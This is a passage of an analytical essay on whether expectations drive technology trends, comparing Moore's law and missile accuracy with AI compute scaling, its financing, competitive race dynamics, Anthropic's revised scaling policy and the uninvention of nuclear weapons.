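In the notation of the bakery example, the time horizon is an output, *y*(*t*). It rises both when companies use more compute and when they find better methods, and the graph shows only the combined effect. The graph has influenced expectations. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it constantly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. But there is little sign so far that anyone uses a time horizon as a design target, the way Neil Lincoln used the expected speed of supercomputers.

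### Many customers and a few buyers

AI computing has far more customers than missile guidance ever had. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week by early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue (current monthly sales times twelve) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the company was so short of servers in April that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Such a shortage explains why a firm would want more computers, even without a forecast.

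A much smaller group makes the buying decisions. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. AI resembles the chip industry in its customers, but the trend could change if the leaders of these five companies changed their minds, as the accuracy of Navy missiles did when officials in a few military offices changed theirs.

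Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to other companies' models and to systems that choose which advertisements and posts to show people. A good deal of this demand would remain even if the largest training runs stopped growing.

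### Contracts and loans that assume growth

The people who plan by the trend have to buy computing capacity years ahead, so they have left plenty of evidence of their plans. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

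OpenAI has also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years starting in 2027, an average of $60 billion a year. In February 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $25 billion, so it can keep the agreement only if its sales grow several times over or investors cover the difference. Robert Noyce did something similar at Fairchild when he promised to sell chips for less than they cost to make.

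The loans behind Anthropic's expansion are even better evidence, because outside lenders had to decide how much they trusted the trend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion in such loans. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

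About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without this protection is repaid last and pays 8.5 percent. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the company leasing them defaults.

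Under these terms, the lenders didn't need to be convinced that AI would keep improving. They could rely on Broadcom and Google for most of the money, and they charged more for the rest. Van Lente described how promises become specifications for engineers who didn't make the promises. Here, a forecast of demand became a lease, the lease secured a loan, and the loan is paying for buildings that somebody will have to use. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so the plan could cost a trillion dollars.

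The contracts assume growing demand, which is not quite the same as planning by a curve. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, describes planning for a range of possible futures, which he calls a "cone of uncertainty", in Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve the 'Buy Too Much or Too Little' Compute Dilemma*. If the company has too little computing, it must turn customers away, but too much idle capacity can bankrupt it. MacKenzie described the expected rate of progress in supercomputers as a similar spur and limit, though Lincoln had a single number to aim at rather than a range like Rao's.

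### From larger models to longer reasoning

Suppliers face the same timing problem as in chipmaking, where production could start only when the last supplier was ready. According to headlines in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortage in 2025 was of the memory chips beside the AI processors and the packaging that joins the two, not of the processors themselves. Firms that make such parts have to expand before the orders arrive, so they too need to estimate how much AI computing people will buy.

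People have also restated the trend as its source changed, much as they revised Moore's law. Until about 2024, "scaling" usually meant giving a larger model more text to learn from. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, and the added size did improve performance. But in April OpenAI announced that software developers would lose access to it in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price.

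In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Both the extra training and the longer answers take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines many tests, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be smaller where answers are hard to check.

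Mollick's objection to Moore's law also applies here. If people call each new source of improvement "scaling", the long success of scaling is weak evidence that anybody's forecast came true. But AI differs from chipmaking because the same data centre can train a large model, run reinforcement learning or serve customers, whereas a chipmaker's expensive equipment for one generation did not solve the next generation's problems. Companies had committed to computing power, and they kept that commitment when one way of using it gave disappointing returns.

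AI has no equivalent of the semiconductor roadmap. Nobody publishes a table of how much compute the industry should use in 2030, with the unsolved problems in red, and laboratories keep their plans secret. Rivals still do business with each other. Google supports the financing of Anthropic's data centres while competing with it, and Anthropic has rented an entire older data centre from Elon Musk's xAI. New generations of chips also give the companies a rough common schedule. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next design. This schedule is much looser than the chip industry's, but spending has still grown rapidly.

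### How long spending can keep growing

The biggest difference from Moore's law is in who or what supplies the growth. Suppose training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a dollar buys *e* times as much computing as the year before. Spending then has to grow by

*s* = *g*/*e* = 5/1.49 ≈ 3.4.

Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year, which is close to this figure. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth in computing and bigger budgets for the other three-quarters. Chipmakers also spent more every year, but their customers paid less for each component. A laboratory that keeps to this trend spends over three times as much on its largest model each year, and about 150 times as much after four years.

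Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings in efficiency, because it would otherwise soon need impossible amounts of energy and money. Lu includes gains from better chips and from methods such as using less precise numbers, activating only part of a model for each token, and wasting less time moving data. Progress in such methods has been fast but uneven. By one estimate, the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in two years, which is a halving about every three months. Lu warns against comparing the two figures directly, and a chip designer couldn't use either to set next year's target. The doublings are required only to sustain the trend. Nobody has to achieve them, and without them compute would grow more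 slowly.

So far the laboratories have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing power. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20 percent of the total kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the total tripled each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total production. For the total to quadruple each year with chips that improve by 49 percent annually, world spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 6 percent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

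Another source of growth, longer training runs, may end sooner. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by about 40 percent a year, which accounted for about a third of the increase in training compute. If a run would take more than about nine months, a company does better to wait for better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027.

The Information reports that capital has become the main bottleneck, while Epoch AI takes Anthropic's loans as a sign that it hasn't. Both could be right about different companies, since few other borrowers have backing from Google and Broadcom. But the cloud companies are using up their own money, and in June 2026 their investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

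Financial analysts do not expect the present growth to last. In the consensus forecast that Vanguard reproduces, the cloud companies' investment rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies that power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Many of the people paying for AI computing expect a lot more of it but don't expect it to grow by the same percentage every year, whereas believers in Moore's law in the 1990s extended the same rate for another 15 years.

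### The critics of scaling

Some researchers think the industry's spending on ever more computing is misdirected. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance has become unreliable, and points to small models that outperform much larger ones released shortly before. Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker had made a related argument in 2024 in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They deny that better performance is simply a product of scale or that every interesting problem needs a large model, and they object that demand for computing rises faster than performance.

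Progress has not stalled so far, and METR's time horizon has grown faster since these arguments were published. Researchers outside the industry also report using AI more. In August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

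The critics' narrower claims have held up better. The withdrawal of GPT-4.5 is what one would expect from Hooker's argument, and Varoquaux and colleagues' point about cost follows from the scaling laws. Reasoning models, however, also use a great deal of compute, at a different stage. The critics were right that a bigger model is often a poor purchase, but this does not show that more computing is also a poor purchase.

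### Forecasts that affect their own subject

AI forecasters have started to worry about the effect that MacKenzie described. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They argue that these forecasts influence the development of AI. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may bring the predicted date closer, while pessimistic ones may do the reverse. They compare this to Moore's law and see a benefit, because a shared timetable could also help people prepare safety research and regulation.

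However, their example of a forecast that changed an industry is Moore's law, and they do not trace any particular AI investment to a prediction about AI. They advise treating compute trends and capital investment as more robust signals than the scaling laws, because investors have their own money at stake. But if forecasts attract investment, the investment partly reflects the forecasts and can't independently confirm them. They do acknowledge that forecasters and laboratories share friends and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes.

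*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) gives more direct evidence that AI researchers make promises to obtain money. Many of the 25 British specialists interviewed, mostly between 2017 and 2019, admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince funders. They also thought that hype could harm their work by raising expectations they couldn't meet. Funders had lost faith in AI twice, in the mid-1970s and around 1990, when ambitious promises failed. Confidence alone did not sustain the field then, though Galanos stresses that useful work continued through both slumps.

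### Whether results or belief came first

The case that spending follows results is strong. The large cloud companies invested slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and soon had hundreds of millions of users. After a delay, the companies increased their investment by more than half in 2024 and by even larger percentages in the next two years. If a self-sustaining belief in growth had driven this spending, it should not have taken a popular product to set it off. Anthropic's lenders had also seen its revenue grow tenfold in 2025. On this reading, the scaling laws are true, customers like the better models, and companies are adding capacity to meet demand, as any firm would.

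Those who think belief came first can answer that the investment is far larger than the results. Patience (2026) notes in *AI Capex 2026* that the combined revenue of the companies that sell AI models is still a fraction of what others are investing on their behalf. A laboratory must also pay to train a model before anyone can use it, so it commits the money before it can demonstrate the results. If the money had gone elsewhere, many of the results that now seem to justify the investment would not exist. Bengio and colleagues describe the developers as "betting" that computing power will remain important, and Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the whole boom as a series of bets on exponential growth.

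The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Results persuaded investors to pay for the next step, but investors had to commit the money before they could see what it would produce. This supports the weak reading of MacKenzie's claim, since expectations clearly affect how soon companies build data centres. It is less clear that people are trying to meet an expected rate, as chipmakers did, because the analysts' forecasts and OpenAI's plans both assume slower growth. The strong reading, that there would be no trend without the expectation, is plausible for the largest projects, which no company could finance from its current sales, but not for AI computing as a whole, which many customers already pay for.

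A disappointing result such as GPT-4.5 offers the best opportunity to tell whether a laboratory is expanding because of evidence or because it believes the trend will continue. OpenAI withdrew the model but tripled its data-centre capacity in the same year. Belief in the trend could explain the expansion, but so could the success of its reasoning models and its growing sales. The company's budgets could settle which explanation is right if they included its purchasing plans from before and after it saw GPT-4.5's results, along with the reasons its managers gave. Cutting orders after a poor result would suggest that a laboratory was following evidence, while keeping to a fixed rate of growth and looking for reasons afterwards would suggest that it was following the trend.

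It would also help to know how much progress depends on compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on this, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it as concluding that models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already holds researchers back severely, but thinks it could still do so later. If AI researchers could keep up the pace on a fixed number of chips, models would keep improving after spending levelled off.

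The analysts' forecast for 2027 to 2030 would provide a test of whether AI progress depends on spending. If investment stays flat and chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, companies will add only about 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, down from 2.5 times now. If METR's time horizon still doubles every few months, better methods must have produced most of the gains. A marked slowdown in that doubling would suggest that the gains had depended on the spending, especially if the laboratories with the most new computers slowed the least.

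## Why a trend that people sustain can be beyond anyone's control

People can sustain a technological trend and still feel unable to stop it, as chipmakers did with Moore's law. The historian Cyrus Mody observed in IEEE Spectrum that everyone who makes or buys chips helps to maintain the law, yet feels subject to it. In his view, even chief executives have little choice, because they believe that their collaborators and competitors have none.

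Mody compares Moore's law to the laws of supply and demand. The price of wheat depends entirely on what people do, but one farmer who keeps a harvest off the market will not raise the price. All the farmers in a large country might raise it if they agreed to hold back their harvests.

The argument that "people made it, so people can stop it" conflates three claims. The weakest is that the trend depends on human action. A stronger claim is that some group could end the trend by acting together, and the strongest is that one member of the group could end it alone. MacKenzie's history of missile guidance is good evidence that accuracy depended on human action, and his argument for a ban on flight tests suggests that two governments could have ended the trend together. But a guidance engineer who resigned in protest would have been replaced, and the trend would have continued.

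Determinists could accept that people make technology. In their theory, according to *Momentum*, an essay on the history of the idea, technology was "a product of human action beyond human control". This can easily happen when each person's best choice depends on what others do.

### Two games between two firms

Suppose two competing firms must each decide whether to keep pace with a trend or slow down. If both keep pace, each gets a payoff of 2. If both slow, each saves money on research and gets 3. A firm that slows alone loses its customers and gets 0. The outcome depends on what a firm gets if it keeps pace while its rival slows.

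| | Rival keeps pace | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps pace | 2 | 2.5 in an assurance game, 4 in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Firm slows | 0 | 3 |

Take 2.5 first. If a firm thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from slowing and

2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

from keeping pace. Slowing pays only if *p* is above 0.8. A firm that is 70 percent sure its rival will slow still does better to keep pace, by 2.35 to 2.1. If both firms expect a race, they race, and each sees that it was right about the other. If both are more than 80 percent sure that the other will slow, they slow, and again both are right.

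Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense, because the firms' beliefs determine which outcome they get, just as the depositors' beliefs did in Merton's example.

Restraint becomes harder as the number of firms grows. Suppose slowing benefits a firm only if every rival also slows, and the rivals decide independently. To be about 80 percent sure that all of them will slow, a firm with four rivals must be about 95 percent sure of each one, and a firm with nine rivals about 98 percent.

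Now suppose the firm that keeps pace alone gets 4, perhaps because it takes most of the market. Keeping pace is then worth 2 + 2*p*, which is more than 3*p* for any *p*. Even a firm that is certain its rival will slow gets 4 by keeping pace and only 3 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both firms expect a race, but the expectation doesn't cause it, since they would keep pace whatever they expected. To stop the race, somebody has to change the payoffs, because changing the firms' beliefs is not enough.

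A fine for keeping pace would do that. If the fine is 1.2, a firm does better by slowing once *p* is above 0.8, as in the assurance game, and the firms' beliefs matter again. If the fine is more than 2, a firm does better by slowing whatever its rival does.

Firms that compete year after year can partly enforce a slowdown themselves. Suppose each firm slows for as long as the other does, but returns to racing permanently if it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until its rival notices, and 2 a year after that. If it values next year's profit at 80 percent of this year's, it loses by cheating as long as the rival notices within three years. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a firm that can win the race outright in that time.

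Mody's explanation, that executives feel locked in because they believe others are, describes an assurance game. It fits the part of chipmaking that depends on a common date, because a chipmaker gains little by getting ahead of its suppliers. The memory-chip market of the 1980s was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because it rewarded the first firm to sell each new generation. The industry probably contained both games. If so, better information about rivals' intentions would have slowed only part of it, and customers would not have welcomed the slowdown because they wanted cheaper chips.

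Belief that a technology is inevitable matters most in an assurance game, because it makes each firm surer that its rivals will continue. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that even if technology does not drive history, there are real consequences when influential people believe it does.

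### Technological momentum

In these games, a firm that slows down loses nothing except ground to its rival. A real organization that slowed down would also leave factories, trained staff and departments without a purpose. Thomas Hughes, the historian who applied the term "reverse salient" to technology, called the combined effect technological momentum. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the 1980s, he said that technology is something people do, not something that happens to them, but also that it has "a tremendous momentum."

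*Technological Momentum* (Hughes, 1994) explains how people can sustain a trend that none of them controls. During the First World War the German chemical company BASF built enormous plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertilizer, using a new process that needed high temperatures and pressures. After the war, the plants could make far more than anyone wanted to buy, and BASF had many engineers who knew this kind of chemistry and had little else to do. Carl Bosch, who ran the company and had helped invent the process, worked with his colleagues to find other uses for it, and in the early 1920s they began using it to make methanol. They then spent more on making petrol from coal than on any other research project of the Weimar years. The Nazi government later ordered the petrol in large quantities.

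BASF's managers had equipment and skills left over from one purpose and looked for another use for them. Nobody at the company had to believe in a trend for this to happen. AI laboratories did something similar when they turned from larger models to longer reasoning.

People can also create momentum on purpose. After 1945 some of the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, expected production to stop. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, spent the next two years expanding the uranium plant in Tennessee, persuading General Electric to operate the plutonium reactors and funding new laboratories and university research. The country had a permanent nuclear weapons industry before politicians could debate whether it needed one.

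Hughes's idea of momentum is compatible with MacKenzie's objection that a technology has no momentum of its own, because the momentum Hughes describes consists of people's investments, skills and jobs. Hughes thought that this momentum grows with the system. A young technology is easy to shape, so social constructivists, who explain technologies by the interests of the people around them, describe that stage well. A mature system influences society more than society influences it, so determinists describe that stage better. But Hughes warned that momentum "is not irresistible."

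American carmakers are his example of a mature system that changed direction. They had built large cars for decades. After 1973, petrol became expensive, buyers turned to small imported cars, and Congress passed fuel and pollution laws that the manufacturers had opposed. Any one of these pressures might have failed alone, but together they affected customers, competitors and engineers.

A smaller group can sometimes change an institution's course if the current approach is failing obviously enough. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015) describes how the US Air Force became so committed to guided missiles for air combat that its F-4 Phantom fighter had no built-in gun. The missiles performed badly over Vietnam, but senior officers kept believing in them. In 1967 a few relatively junior officers had a gun mounted on the outside of the aircraft, and pilots could see within weeks whether it worked.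 Nobody could test nuclear missiles in combat, which may be one reason arguments about their accuracy lasted so long.

Hughes said less about what happens to old systems. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend his account to the later stages named in their title. A trend can still end, even if momentum delays it.

### Competition as selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has defended a limited form of technological determinism. He thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right, mostly because they look at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see people making many choices. Over a century and across many countries, military and economic competition limits which choices last. A country that rejects a useful weapon may lose a war or have to copy its neighbours, and a firm that rejects a cheaper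 process may go bankrupt.

This mechanism doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. Imagine ten firms of equal size, nine of which decide to slow down. The tenth keeps pace and as a result grows 20 percent faster each year than the others. After *t* years, the ratio of its size to that of the other nine combined is

(1/9) × 1.2^*t*.

The firm that keeps pace has half the market after 12 years and about 90 percent after 24. A historian would then find that this firm had nearly all the industry's business, although nine out of ten managements had chosen not to keep pace.

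Competition has this effect only where competitors benefit from keeping pace and can take business or territory from one another. London's electricity companies could not take territory from one another, because from 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept them within the boundaries of local governments, which the British valued and wanted to protect. In the early twentieth century, Chicago had a single cheap, efficient system. In greater London, Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counts 65 electrical utilities with 70 power stations and ten different frequencies, even though British engineers knew how to build larger systems.

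London could go on like this for decades because Chicago's power company could not sell electricity there. Londoners paid high prices as a result of their choice, and Parliament eventually changed course and set up a national grid under a 1926 law. The case supports Dafoe over half a century and Hughes over a shorter period. People living under the old system would have had good reason to say Britain had declined to follow the trend.

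Missile accuracy also fits Dafoe's argument poorly. Neither superpower ever lost a nuclear war because its missiles were inaccurate, so defeat could not have selected for accuracy. Fear of defeat had to drive the trend instead, and governments could misjudge whether inaccurate missiles would lose them a war. The US Navy stayed out of the competition over accuracy for years and was no weaker as a result. Among airlines, competition worked against the expected trend.

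### Winner's criticism of constructivism

The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in a 1993 essay that constructivists neglected large-scale dynamics of this kind. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker had made constructivism well known with a study of the bicycle. As Hughes summarizes it, sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men each wanted something different from a bicycle, manufacturers offered them various designs, and the strength of the groups determined which design survived. Winner objected that such studies leave out people who had no say, and he thought technological change might have dynamics that researchers would never see by asking what each group wanted.

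In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their goals to suit the means they already have (Winner, 1977). BASF's search for a use for its high-pressure plants closely fits this description. Someone studying which groups wanted synthetic petrol in 1925 could easily miss that the company already had the plants.

Constructivists answer that they never denied that technologies become hard to change. Bijker argued that people who work with an established design come to share a "technological frame", a set of goals, methods and standards that limits what they think of trying. Constructivists also want to know how a large-scale force such as competition reaches the people who act on it. Competition leads to spending on a gyroscope only when an official worries about a rival and puts money in a budget.

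Winner's criticism is fair to the bicycle study, because that study covers a product that small firms could redesign every year. It is less fair to MacKenzie, whose explanation of missile accuracy included rivalry between the superpowers and between the armed services. The two sides disagree mostly about emphasis. Researchers who start with the laboratory may underestimate how few choices its director had, and those who start with competition may miss a case like the Navy's.

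### GlobalFoundries leaves the leading edge

Mody wrote that even the heads of chip companies were largely locked into Moore's law. But GlobalFoundries, which makes chips that other companies design, stopped trying to keep pace on 27 August 2018, when it announced that it was putting its 7-nanometre programme "on hold indefinitely" and cutting staff (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Ten months earlier, its executives had said it would be producing such chips by the end of 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reports that the company had already installed at least one of the very expensive ultraviolet lithography machines it would need for later generations.

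In *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*, the company's technology chief, Gary Patton, explained to Samuel Moore that research costs were rising with each generation while the number of customers at the leading edge was falling. Patton enjoyed the technical challenge but said he couldn't dispute the numbers. He expected about three-quarters of the market in 2022 to be for chips of 12 nanometres and above. GlobalFoundries moved engineers and money to those chips, including ones for radio and cars, and thought it would probably sell the lithography machines.

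In the games above, a firm that slows alone gets 0. But if it can earn 2.2 in another part of the market, it does better to leave than to stay in the race and earn 2, whatever its rivals do. GlobalFoundries thought it had a better alternative, and it left despite the sunk cost of its machines and its public promises. Executives may feel more locked in than they are, at least when they have other customers to serve.

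The trend continued without GlobalFoundries. Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still competing at the leading edge, and AMD, which had been GlobalFoundries' biggest customer for processors, gave its 7-nanometre work to TSMC. The departure may even have helped the remaining firms by leaving them one fewer competitor for a small number of customers. The trend had also continued after Intel withdrew from memory chips in 1985.

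Other companies had more power over the trend. In 2018 the Dutch firm ASML was the only one selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and if it had stopped selling them, chipmakers could not have followed their plans for the smallest chips. ASML could have delayed the whole industry but had no reason to, since it made its money by selling the machines. When people say that nobody can stop a trend, they may mean that nobody has the means, or that those who have the means would lose too much by using them. In the second case, a law or a subsidy can change the incentives.

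### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GlobalFoundries left a race, whereas Anthropic promised to pause if its own race became too dangerous, and later withdrew the promise. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The commitment applied whatever other companies did, so Anthropic had in effect promised to slow down alone if necessary.

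The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic thus changed its policy in response to what it expected its rivals to do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

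The change had other causes besides competition. In a post about it, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, a model might know enough biology to pass the quick tests, but the company might still be unable to show that it was dangerous. This made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that nobody can yet protect a model against theft by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

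The same post contains some evidence that one company can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic also introduced its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, with what it calls a reasonable burden. Restraint spread when it required little sacrifice, but keeping the promise to pause would have required much more.

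In an appendix to the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads the field and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have safeguards that support such a case and it doesn't. A firm in an assurance game would want to make the second promise, because it prefers to slow down if the others do. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise without committing itself to much, since Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

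Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is consistent with either game. Suppose it thought there was a 30 percent chance that its rivals would slow. Slowing would then be worth 0.9, while keeping pace would be worth 2.15 in the assurance game and 2.6 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it would keep going in both. A company would act differently in the two games only if it were nearly certain that its rivals would slow, and no leading AI developer has been in that position.

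Withdrawing the promise may have made that position harder to reach. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. If rival executives agree, each will think the others less likely to slow down. That would do harm in an assurance game but make little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where the promises could not have held without enforcement.

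### Losing influence without a decision

Identifiable people at GlobalFoundries and Anthropic made decisions on particular dates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that societies could lose control of their future without any comparable decision and without any AI system trying to seize power.

They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do more of the work, companies and governments will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Each employer that replaces staff may only be trying to keep up with its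 competitors, since, as in Dafoe's argument, those who refuse lose out to those who don't.

One step in the argument, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", resembles Merton's bank. If firms and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop paying for training in it and put the money elsewhere, often into AI. There are then fewer skilled people to do the work, which makes AI more likely to take over and can bring the change forward. But if AI turns out to do the work badly, the process is checked, because the remaining specialists can charge more and new students have a reason to train.

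In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the people who might stop the trend together become less able to do so as it continues, whereas the players in the two games keep the same power however many rounds they play. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, for instance, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to the public. People acting together might therefore be able to end a trend today but not in twenty years.

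*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a large assumption for a trend that needs several times as much computing every year. If progress levelled off while people still did most of the work, they would keep much of their leverage. Norway also makes the comparison with oil states less bleak, because it has remained a democracy through half a century of large oil revenues. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example is more encouraging for countries that settle who controls AI wealth before they come to depend on it.

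## What it would take to break the commitment to AI scaling

A trend that no single firm can stop may still end if people withhold what it needs. In 1971 Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program by refusing to fund it. Skill is a less obvious input. In 1995 MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether nuclear weapons could disappear because nobody knew how to make them any more.

### Uninventing nuclear weapons

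MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the conventional view that nobody can undo a discovery and the physics is in textbooks. Designing a weapon, they said, also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not put into words and perhaps can't, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. People acquire it by working with someone who has it, so it can die out.

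"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines but left out some of the physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. A prediction of a bomb's explosive power counted as pretty good if it came within 25 percent. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and found he couldn't. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful, and one interviewee thought the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

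The history of the bomb also suggested that knowing the physics was not enough to build one. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Although a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, Soviet scientists took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the original took. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two test bombs failed in 1953, one so badly that it left its tower standing.

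None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build reactors and factories, and Livermore had chosen an untried design. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. Some of the designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted most of this, and added that anyone starting again would benefit from knowing that a bomb is possible. They concluded that after a break of perhaps two generations, a country would have to reinvent the weapon, which might take long enough for other countries to notice.

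An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests that designing a bomb is easier than MacKenzie and Spinardi implied. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information and asked them to design a credible bomb. The physicists succeeded, but nobody built their design, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described lies in casting, machining and assembling the parts.

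### What happened after testing stopped

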